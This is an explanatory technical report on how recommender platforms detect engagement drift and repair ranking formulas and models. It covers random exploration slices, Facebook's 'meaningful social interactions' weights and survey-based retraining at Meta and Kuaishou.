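Across all experiments, the method reported drift that wasn't there in 0% to 20% of runs. The paper describes this as low, but 20% is high for a test set to a 1% significance level. The weakest effects were indistinguishable from false alarms.

ADWIN detected performative drift more reliably than CB-PDD when paired with a model that caused the drift, but it can't distinguish performative drift from other kinds. DDM, an older detector that signals drift when a model's error rate rises, failed in every scenario because feedback can reduce errors.

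CB-PDD has several weaknesses that matter for recommenders. It struggled when sudden outside changes came more often than the label swaps. Detection also began to fall once a model that caused its own drift handled a quarter of the cases, so a platform might have to give most of its traffic to arbitrary predictions. CB-PDD never detected any drift in credit-card data where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. The rarest response that Kuaishou's models predict has a similar rate, about 0.2%.

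Nobody has shown that CB-PDD works on a live recommender. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested it in simulations and on three public datasets to which they had added artificial feedback. On two of these, which covered drinking water and loans, it performed almost perfectly except when the feedback was weakest. Results from a recommender would also be harder to interpret, because showing more cooking videos raises cooking views on the same day even if nobody's interest has changed.

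### A small slice of random recommendations

A more practical comparison is to show people a few videos selected at random. The model does not choose these videos, so people's responses to them do not depend on its current rankings.

*KuaiRand* (2022) describes how Kuaishou inserted random videos into recommendations on its live app. For about two weeks, each time the recommender produced a list, the system had a fixed chance of replacing one video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. It made 1,186,059 replacements and recorded 12 kinds of feedback. The 27,285 users received about 43 random videos each on average, too few to measure one person's tastes but plenty to measure a group's.

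Suppose gardening's share of viewing has halved since March. If people still click on 9% of the gardening videos in the random slice, as they did in March, their interest hasn't changed and the main feed is probably showing them fewer. If they now click on 5%, they have lost interest. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall as small as 9% to 8% would take about 12,000 random showings of gardening videos in each period. Because the comparison needs showings from before the fall, the team has to start the slice before there is a problem.

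The recommender could still have caused a loss of interest measured in the random slice, because months of cooking videos may have changed what people like. The slice separates what the feed supplies from what people currently want, but finding out whether the recommender shaped those preferences requires a long-term holdout group.

Random videos are usually worse than chosen ones. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, says they inevitably hurt users' experience and the platform's revenue, so platforms limit them to a small percentage of traffic. Kuaishou also removed advertisements and other spam from its pool before choosing videos at random, which makes the random videos less unpleasant but means they represent only what was left in the pool.

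Some researchers want to avoid random recommendations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) proposes correcting for the recommender's influence mathematically. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tries to predict, before a company launches a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences, but had not yet applied its method to real users' data. For diagnosis, a real random slice has the advantage of requiring fewer assumptions about how people behave.

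### Netflix's counterfactual framework

Netflix gets more out of a limited amount of randomness by recording the probability of each choice. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a framework that the company has built up over several years. The framework's exploration module picks items partly at random and logs the probability of each pick. Analysts then weight each result by one divided by that probability, as TikTok does with survey answers, so they can use the same logs to estimate what a different recommender would have achieved.

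One use is to ask what Netflix would lose by removing an item, given that the recommender would put something else in its place. For systems with several stages, the framework multiplies two quantities:

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality

An item's irreplaceability is how much engagement it adds when it is eligible to appear, and its universality is how often it is eligible. Suppose users watch something in 30% of the sessions where a row of homepage titles could appear, and would do so in 28% without the row. The row's irreplaceability is 2 percentage points. If it is eligible in half of all sessions, its incrementality is half of that, or 1 point, far less than the raw 30% suggests.

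Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of 11 live experiments in which Netflix had removed rows. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in those results. In another case, monitoring showed a sudden dip for one title while similar titles stayed stable. Engineers traced the dip to an error in how the system assigned positive responses to that title. From the raw viewing figures alone, they might have concluded that people had lost interest in it.

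The framework measures the value of items and of model decisions, but the paper does not use it to detect narrowing or falling satisfaction. A team could adapt it by keeping March's ranking model and using June's logs to estimate how the two models would perform with June's users. If March's model would have produced better survey answers, the newer model is probably at fault. But the method can't evaluate choices that the current system never makes. If gardening videos have no chance of appearing, reweighting the logs can't show how users would respond to them.

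### From alarm to repair

No one has published a test of a complete procedure from alarm to repair on a live recommender, so the one below is a proposal that combines parts with different track records. Drifter and Netflix's framework run on live systems, and Kuaishou's random slice came from one. The stability index and Page-Hinkley have long histories in lending and manufacturing, and researchers have tested ADWIN mainly on simulated and benchmark data. None of these track records shows how well the parts detect engagement drift.

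After an alarm, the team should first check for broken inputs and mislabelled responses, because these are common and make every later comparison unreliable. It should then repeat the comparison with the same season, the same users and an unchanged set of categories. If the difference remains, the team can compare three things with the reference period: what the feed showed, what people watched, and how they responded to the random slice. Finally, it should look at recent survey answers, because a narrower feed may not need repair if people are equally happy with it.

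| Finding | Likely cause | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An input's coverage collapses, or one title's responses suddenly dip | Faulty data | Fix the data; discard the affected records before any retraining |
| The alarm disappears with the same season and the same users | Calendar or new audience | Leave the ranking alone |
| The feed narrows right after a weight change or launch; random-slice responses are steady | The objective | Reverse the change or adjust the ranking formula |
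| The feed narrows gradually with no such change; random-slice responses are steady | Feedback loop | Add exploration and variety rules |
| Responses change in the random slice and in the holdout group | Tastes changed for outside reasons | Retrain on recent data as usual |
| Responses change in the random slice but not in the holdout group | The recommender may be changing tastes | Restore variety; don't retrain on recent logs alone |
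| Engagement rises but survey answers get worse, whatever happens to variety | Engagement has become a worse proxy | Add survey data to the objective and retrain part of the model |

A team needs stronger evidence for actions that are harder to undo. One alarm justifies an investigation. A suspicious coincidence in timing may be enough to justify reversing last week's weight change, because the reversal is quick and the team can restore the new weight if nothing improves. Retraining towards a new objective changes many recommendations at once, so the surveys and the random slice should both show the same problem before the team does it.

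## Changing the ranking formula without retraining

The fastest repair is to change how the server combines the prediction models' outputs, leaving the models themselves alone. Engineers only have to edit a few numbers, and they can restore the old ones if the feed gets worse, but the new numbers are hard to choose.

### Two items and one weight

Suppose a service ranks items by this score:

score = P(click) + w × P(satisfied)

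A clickbait item has a click probability of 0.30 and a predicted satisfaction of 0.35. A second item has 0.20 and 0.80.

| w | Clickbait item | Second item | Ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | Clickbait |
| 0.10 | 0.335 | 0.280 | Clickbait |
| 0.22 | 0.377 | 0.376 | Clickbait |
| 0.25 | 0.388 | 0.400 | Second item |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.600 | Second item |

The scores are equal when 0.45w = 0.10, so the order flips once w exceeds about 0.22. For any pair like this, the order flips when w passes the gap in clicks divided by the gap in satisfaction. Raising w therefore reorders the feed gradually, starting with the pairs where a small loss of clicks brings a large gain in satisfaction. Setting w at 0.25 means valuing one click as much as four satisfied viewers.

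The effect of a weight also depends on how good the satisfaction model is. A model with little information makes predictions close to the average. If it captured only a fifth of the difference between these two items, it might predict 0.53 and 0.62, and w would have to exceed 1.11 to reverse their order. A team that later installs a better satisfaction model without adjusting w could change the feed far more than it intended.

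### Why the best weight is hard to find

The arithmetic shows which item a given w ranks first, but not which w brings more people back over a year. Suppose 60% of users open the app on a given day, and a better weight would raise this to 60.06%. By a standard calculation, a team needs about 10 million users in each group of an experiment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kuaishou's logs, described earlier, include seven predicted responses, and testing every combination of five values for each of their weights would take 78,125 groups. Cunningham and colleagues report that real formulas often have hundreds of additional terms.

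The search also gets harder near the best weight, because retention barely changes with w there. If the loss in retention grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, halving that distance cuts the loss to a quarter, and detecting a loss that small takes 16 times as many users. However, a weight slightly off the best one reduces retention very little.

Ordinary logs contain far more data, but they have the bias mentioned earlier. People who save recipes may return more often because they love cooking, and they might have returned no matter what the ranker showed them. A model fitted to those logs would give saves too much weight.

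Some terms, including Facebook's quality scores, reduce activity at first and bring benefits only much later. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to convince colleagues that a change that hurts their current metrics will be good in two years.

Theory can at least narrow the search. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model a ranker that must put the better of two items first using noisy predictions of several responses. If the errors in those predictions are independent, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

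weight on a response ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

Value-faithfulness is how much higher the predicted response is, on average, for the item the user values more. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the platform trained the model on a different sample of data. Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, while survey answers have 0.10 and 0.04 (invented figures). The rule gives clicks a weight of 5 and survey answers 2.5. Survey answers are more faithful but get half the weight because their predictions have four times the variance. Collecting more answers would reduce the variance and justify a higher weight.

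Milli and colleagues tested the rule on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They had no survey data, so they assumed that a "love" reaction showed that a user valued a link, and rated the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. Weights from the rule produced more of this value than Facebook's own weights. They also produced more than weights that used the same definition of value but ignored noise. This second comparison is more informative because both sets of weights had the same target. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-rated sites, although the rule was not designed to achieve either. The test only re-ranked old data, so no users saw the new rankings.

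Producers also respond to the weights. In the model, rival producers put equal effort into gaming the formula, so their efforts cancel out and the best weights for users stay the same. But the model assumes that gaming never changes an item's quality, and Facebook's experience in 2018 gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### Asking people whether they would come back

Bakhshi and colleagues describe how Meta added a survey-based term to an existing video ranking. Their survey, Retentive Relevance, asks people how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The five answers range from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The question appears after randomly chosen videos, including ones people skipped. The researchers collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

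They first checked whether the survey answers helped predict who would come back the next day. A model that used people's recent behaviour was right 78% of the time without the survey answer and 83% with it. Among people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, did not significantly improve the predictions.

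Some of this gain may come from the person rather than the video. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say they are likely to return, whatever they just watched. The model already accounted for each person's activity over the previous 28 days, which should remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all.

To predict everyone else's answers, Meta uses logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model:

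P(positive answer) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is a list of inputs about the user and the video, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The inputs include the existing models' predictions of engagement, the video's details and signs of negative feedback. For training, "likely" and "very likely" count as positive, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. The researchers dropped neutral answers because they made the model worse. Meta had to train this small model but could leave the large models underneath unchanged.

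The ranker then adjusts each video's ordinary score according to the predicted probability, p:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise it leaves the score alone.

The researchers chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the predictions above it would be right. For the lower threshold, they aimed for 60% of the predictions below it to be right, so the viewer might have welcomed roughly two in five demoted videos. The demotion increases gradually as the prediction falls, which limits the harm from these mistakes, since a video at 0.36 loses only a tenth as much as one at 0.18. The boost is all or nothing, so a video at 0.77 gets the full boost and one at 0.75 gets none.

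Under these rules, with predicted satisfaction as p and β set to 0.5, the clickbait item above loses 0.015, which leaves it at 0.285. The second item gains α, so it ranks first only if α exceeds 0.085. Unlike a plain weighted sum, these rules ignore differences between two items in the middle range, where the model's predictions are least certain.

Meta tested the change for 14 days. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals.

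| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The table's heading gives the results as percentage changes, but its footnote and the paper's text give them as percentage points. Percentage changes seem more likely, because sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. If so, the test group had about one extra session for every 3,300, though the true figure could be close to zero, and "Not interested" taps fell by about 26 in every 1,000.

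The gain in retention is therefore tiny, while the fall in complaints is clearer. The result still matters because, in 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using item-level surveys in ranking helps retention. But Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes and do not report whether the test group gave better survey answers. Two weeks is also a short time. Their abstract in the version published at the 2026 ICWSM conference refers to "short-horizon retention", although the title still refers to "long-term user value".

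### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is the best-documented case of a platform rebalancing its formula and creating a new proxy problem. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. It would also prioritise posts from friends and family over public content. He warned publishers and businesses that they might lose reach, and said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

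Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for people's wellbeing and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that internal documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and the company feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, but a formula that increases commenting doesn't necessarily make the comments more meaningful.

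Facebook had little more than a month to choose the weights, Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's account of the internal notes. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post as a result. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

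| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for some event replies, but their other values match. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, or roughly five words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

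Suppose the multiplier for friends was 1. A holiday photo with 100 likes from friends would earn 100 points, while a news story with a dozen one-sentence angry comments from strangers would earn 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108. The formula did not distinguish arguments from other conversations. Although the multiplier favoured friends, as the survey suggested it should, a comment was worth so much more than a like that a few angry comments from strangers could still outrank many likes from friends.

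The change worked by the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell as predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 internal note that lists time spent viewing the News Feed among the gains. In India, however, the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones by April 2018, and Facebook later gave video more weight in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that the metric no longer helped increase sessions.

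The evidence on satisfaction also conflicts. In the holdout test mentioned earlier, slightly more people chose the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking. But in repeated surveys over the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. The holdout comparison is better evidence about the ranking itself, because both groups experienced the same news and scandals. But if the ranking led publishers to write angrier posts, the comparison would miss that harm, because the holdout group would see those posts too.

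Several publishers and political parties told Facebook that this was happening. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to the company that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while videos and articles on self-care struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. An internal study in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments beneath them were negative.

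Some of these witnesses had a grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Politics was also changing for other reasons. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reported an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip that found divisive topics doing better a year after the overhaul, but it had no control group to separate the overhaul's effect from those other changes. The stronger evidence is that a political party and a publisher described the same incentive, that this incentive follows directly from the points, and that Facebook's own researchers had found misinformation and toxicity unusually common among reshares.

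Facebook had replaced one proxy with another. Comments may have been a reasonable sign of meaningful contact while nobody was trying to provoke them to raise a post's ranking. Once comments determined how widely a post spread, professional content producers had a reason to do so.

### Taking the weights out again

One term in the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rise even if the viewer had little interest in it. Early tests showed that reducing this term slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020.

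Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to the memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By 2020, the company could reject a change meant to improve meaningful contact because it lowered the points originally used to measure that contact.

Employees also changed individual weights. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook began weighting every emoji reaction at five times a like in 2017. The company later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, then announced internally in September 2020 that it would be worth nothing. A planning document from that July shows staff had asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

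Applying a different formula to one topic works only if the system can recognise the topic. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, notes that the classifier for civic content missed a lot in many countries at risk of violence. The company therefore planned to test removing the downstream term from all content in those countries for a month. It would compare this with two other changes, one slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares and the other demoting posts that had already passed through at least two reshares.

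In August 2021, Facebook announced a broader change to political content. In *Political Content in Feeds*, a post the company kept updating, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) said Facebook would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares and more on predicted negative feedback. In May 2022, they reported that people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. Facebook extended the change worldwide that July.

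The announcement understated what Facebook had done. Facebook had removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic posts, according to an internal document cited in a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which is quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*. People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the decline.

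In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Removing the comment and share weights changes which political posts do well, whereas demotion pushes down good and bad ones alike. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. An internal presentation included a warning that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting and objected mainly to divisiveness and misinformation. The Washington Times (2023) cites an internal analysis that described heavy demotion as a "high and inefficient cost", and reports that Meta had moved to a more gradual approach by the summer of 2022.

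Outside data shows that the combined effect was large. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations posted as much as before. Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, rose by about 78%, so a general decline in Facebook use is unlikely to explain the fall. But reactions are only a stand-in for views, and the study can't separate the effect of the missing comment and share weights from the effect of demoting whole topics.

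Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality outlets lost the most, which seems to conflict with the internal finding about trusted publishers. Both may be right, because the internal figures cover views during the harshest demotion and the study covers reactions over several years.

Meta has since changed course. In 2023, it said it was giving more weight to survey-based predictions of whether people would find political posts informative or worth their time. In January 2025, it announced a new approach, and reactions to news recovered, especially for low-quality outlets. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company will treat political posts more like other content.

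### Quality scores and predicted dislikes

Comments were a poor signal partly because they don't show whether people liked what they saw. Two other kinds of term address this more directly. One is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer and rates, for example, how likely an item is to be clickbait. In the Facebook test mentioned earlier, removing quality terms raised activity at first and lowered it later; views were up by about 0.4% after a month. The clickbait and ad-farm terms had the largest effects.

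A predicted dislike is specific to each user. In the two-item example, suppose the chance of a dislike is 0.04 for the clickbait item and 0.01 for the other. With a dislike weight of −5 and no satisfaction term, their scores are 0.10 and 0.15, so the better item ranks first. Any weight more negative than about −3.3 gives the same ranking.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis of a model that predicts dislikes from light forms of negative feedback, such as tapping the X in the corner of a post. People whose ranking used the model gave more favourable answers to three survey questions than a control group did.

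| Outcome | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Post is "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Post helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

These are large effects for a ranking change. They are more convincing because Facebook trained the model on taps on the X but judged it by surveys, and a model that had only learned to avoid those taps might not have improved the survey answers. However, the analysis is internal, and the published summary doesn't give the length of the test or its effect on retention.

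Predicted survey responses can serve as quality terms too. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether people were likely to call it worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Coordinated groups can misuse both surveys and dislikes. Some platforms limit how much one user's negative feedback counts, and Facebook found that dislikes from diverse users identified low-quality sources well.

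A language model can supply new terms without feedback from users. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts from people's own X feeds with the values the posts expressed, such as caring or achievement. Users set a weight for each value, and the system reordered the posts accordingly. The new order was almost uncorrelated with X's (average rank correlation 0.06). In two blinded experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which feed followed their values, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. People may recognise a feed without being happier with it, and nobody used these feeds over a period of weeks.

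### What new weights cannot repair

Changing the weights can't promote gardening videos if the retrieval stage doesn't fetch any. The early ranking stage can also limit the effect of new weights. On Instagram's Explore page, this stage is trained to imitate the final one, so after the formula changes, it keeps selecting items that suit the old formula until engineers retrain it. A test of new weights may therefore understate the effect they could have.

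New weights also don't stop the feedback loop. If the system learns satisfaction mostly from the topics it already shows, a satisfaction term can narrow a feed just as a click term can. The weights don't determine how producers will respond either, as Facebook discovered only after launch. A team that changes its formula should assume the new signal will become less reliable, and keep checking it against survey answers that the ranker does not use.

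Changing the weights in the ranking formula cannot add information that the predictions lack. If two videos have the same predicted click probability and satisfaction, they get the same score whatever the weights, even if viewers are glad they watched one and regret watching the other. To separate them, the platform has to train a new model, as Meta did with its User True Interest Survey model.

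## Retraining part of the model

A platform that has to train something new can usually keep most of its existing model. The options below are ordered by how much of the model they change.

| What changes | What this can correct | What stays in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small layer on top of the existing predictions | How the predictions combine into an estimate of satisfaction | All the existing models |
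| The final layer | How much each internal feature counts | The features themselves |
| An adapter inside the network | Some of the features | Most of the network |
| Selected embeddings | What the system has learned about particular people or items | The rules it applies to everyone |
| All parameters, starting from their current values, on reweighted data | Features and weights throughout | Some habits from earlier training |
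| All parameters, starting from random values | Anything the data can teach | Gaps and biases in the data |

Deeper changes can correct more but generally need more data, and data on satisfaction is scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that people answer fewer than 2% of those surveys:

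0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days, and a video with 50,000 views would get fewer than five answers. A service with a billion views a day could still collect almost 100,000 answers daily, which is plenty to train a small model but very little for a large network.

### A small layer on top of the existing predictions

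Meta's User True Interest Survey model needs few survey answers because it is a light model that builds on the main ranker's predictions. Each day, Facebook asks people in a random share of viewing sessions how well a video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, then reduces each one to a yes or a no. The model learns to predict a yes from the main ranker's predictions and some new features describing the user's behaviour and the video. The Retentive Relevance layer described in the last section works in much the same way.

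Meta compared the new model with the rule it had previously used to guess people's interests. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that were real matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. These percentages imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were real matches, which gives the following counts.

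| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rule | Survey model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly labelled as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Mismatches correctly identified | 416 | 456 |

The old rule was slightly less accurate than assuming that no video matches anyone's interests, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The Social Media Today comparison mentioned earlier, in which alignment with users' interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%, also needs correcting. The 48.3% is the old rule's precision, while the higher figure appears to be the new model's accuracy. Precision rose by 15 points, and more than a third of the new model's predicted matches are still wrong.

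In a live test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure in its post.

The final ranking formula uses the layer's score to boost likely matches modestly and demote likely mismatches. Before this final ranking, Meta also uses the score to re-rank each user's list of inferred interests, which changes the videos the system retrieves, and trains some retrieval models to imitate the survey model's predictions.

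This repair leaves the main ranker as it was, so the layer still gives two videos the same score if they have the same predictions and extra features. The survey question also limits what the layer can correct, because someone who regrets spending an hour on celebrity gossip might truthfully say that every video matched their interests.

### The final layer

A ranking network may contain useful information that never reaches its predictions. The lower layers turn data about the viewer and the video into a list of numbers, called features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the network has learned a good feature but gives it a low weight, retraining the final layer is enough.

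*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that an image-recognition network had learned to recognise birds but was relying too much on the backgrounds. The researchers trained the network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 95% of the birds appeared against the expected background. The network's accuracy on its worst group of test pictures was only 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

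The repair replaces the final layer with one trained on a small dataset containing equal numbers of every combination of bird and background, including waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on four tasks.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
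| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the original training data, where the misleading cue usually works. Similarly, a repaired recommender may predict the clicks in an ordinary log less accurately, so a health check based only on click predictions would report a fault.

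The team only has to compute the features once, and fitting the new layer then takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million pictures. Getting the balanced data is harder. In a recommender, shouting might correspond to the background, and whether people value the video might correspond to the bird. The team would then need survey answers about loud videos that people valued and quiet ones that they didn't, as well as the more common combinations. Fresh answers would also be better than reused training data, which gave Kirichenko and colleagues worse results.

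Retraining the final layer fails if the network never learned the right feature. In one test, each picture had a handwritten digit in its top half and a photo of a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit alone always gave the right answer during training, the researchers could not recover good information about the vehicles from the network's features. Similarly, training a recommender only to predict clicks does little to make it encode anything about satisfaction that doesn't also affect clicks.

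A feature can also mix wanted and unwanted information. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to photos of skin lesions. In the training data, coloured patches appeared next to many harmless lesions but never next to cancers. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on harmless lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. The retrained final layer kept some features that responded to the lesion in photos without a patch, but to the patch in photos with one. The layer has only one weight for each feature, so it can't keep the first response and remove the second.

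Le and colleagues identified these features from maps showing which parts of a picture activate the network, and they acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. Neither paper tested a recommender.

### An adapter inside the network

Kuaishou's system, EASQ, changes the features themselves. It uses a low-rank adapter, which adds a small correction to the output of an existing layer. If the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀, then

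h = W₀x

h_adapter = BAx

A and B are narrow matrices, so they contain few numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. An adapter of rank 8 (the width of the narrow matrices) adds 16,000 weights, or 1.6% as many.

With so few survey answers, ordinary joint training would swamp them with clicks and watch time. Li and colleagues therefore give the surveys a separate path through the network. Two groups of small expert networks sit above the adapter. One predicts people's behaviour and the other predicts their survey answers, using these inputs:

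behaviour input = h + stop(h_adapter)

satisfaction input = stop(h) + h_adapter

The stop function passes numbers forward but blocks gradients, which determine how parameters change during training. The behaviour experts can therefore use the adapter's correction, but errors in predicting clicks don't change the adapter. Errors in predicting survey answers change the adapter but not W₀.

Within each group, a gate decides how much each expert contributes:

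prediction = Σ gateₖ · expertₖ(input), with gate = max(0, W_gate · input)

An expert whose gate is zero contributes nothing, so different inputs can use different numbers of experts.

Both groups learn from pairs of videos. If ŷ is the behaviour score and ŝ is the satisfaction score, the losses are

L_main = −Σ log σ(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ), where people's behaviour favours video i over video j

L_satisfaction = −Σ log σ(ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ), where survey answers favour i over j

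Kuaishou ranks videos by ŷ alone, so a third loss transfers the survey preferences to that score:

L_preference = −log σ( β [ log(ŷ⁺/ŝ⁺) − log(ŷ⁻/ŝ⁻) ] ), with β = 0.1

The + marks the video with the better survey answer and the − marks the one with the worse. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. That method compares the model with a frozen copy. EASQ replaces the frozen copy with its own satisfaction score, because a frozen copy would soon be out of date on a service that trains its model continuously.

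Suppose someone was satisfied with the chair-building clip and dissatisfied with the parking row. The behaviour scores are 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so they rank the two in the wrong order. The satisfaction scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The expression in square brackets is −1.39 and the loss is 0.765. If training reversed the behaviour scores, the expression would be zero and the loss would be 0.693.

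The preference loss would still push the scores apart after that, and almost as hard, because β is so small. Something else has to limit it. The system minimises a total,

L_total = L_main + λ₁ L_satisfaction + λ₂ L_preference

in which the behaviour loss pulls the other way. This fits the paper's finding that raising λ₂ improves the results up to a point and then makes them worse.

EASQ is therefore not a pure adapter, because the original weights continue to change.

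| Part of the model | Learns from behaviour | Learns from surveys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network and behaviour experts | Yes | Only through the preference loss |
| Adapter and satisfaction experts | No | Yes |

### What Kuaishou's tests found

On past data, EASQ predicted survey preferences better than three other ways of using the same answers. One of these added the surveys as ordinary training data to the ranking model by He and colleagues described at the start. On one part of the app, that version ranked a satisfying video first 43.8% of the time, compared with 47.7% for EASQ. For the top ten, the figures were almost equal, at 90.6% and 90.8%.

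Li and colleagues then removed or simplified one component at a time. The results got worse when they removed the preference loss or replaced the groups of experts with single networks, and worst when they removed the adapter. Without the adapter, the satisfaction experts could use only the features that the original network had learned from behaviour, much as in final-layer retraining. The large drop suggests that those features lacked some of what people's satisfaction depended on.

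The live test ran for seven days on two parts of the app and used 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-day lifetime (retention) | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

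The similar results on both parts of the app make a fluke less likely. But the gain in retention is only about one part in 2,400, and seven days is too short to show whether it lasts.

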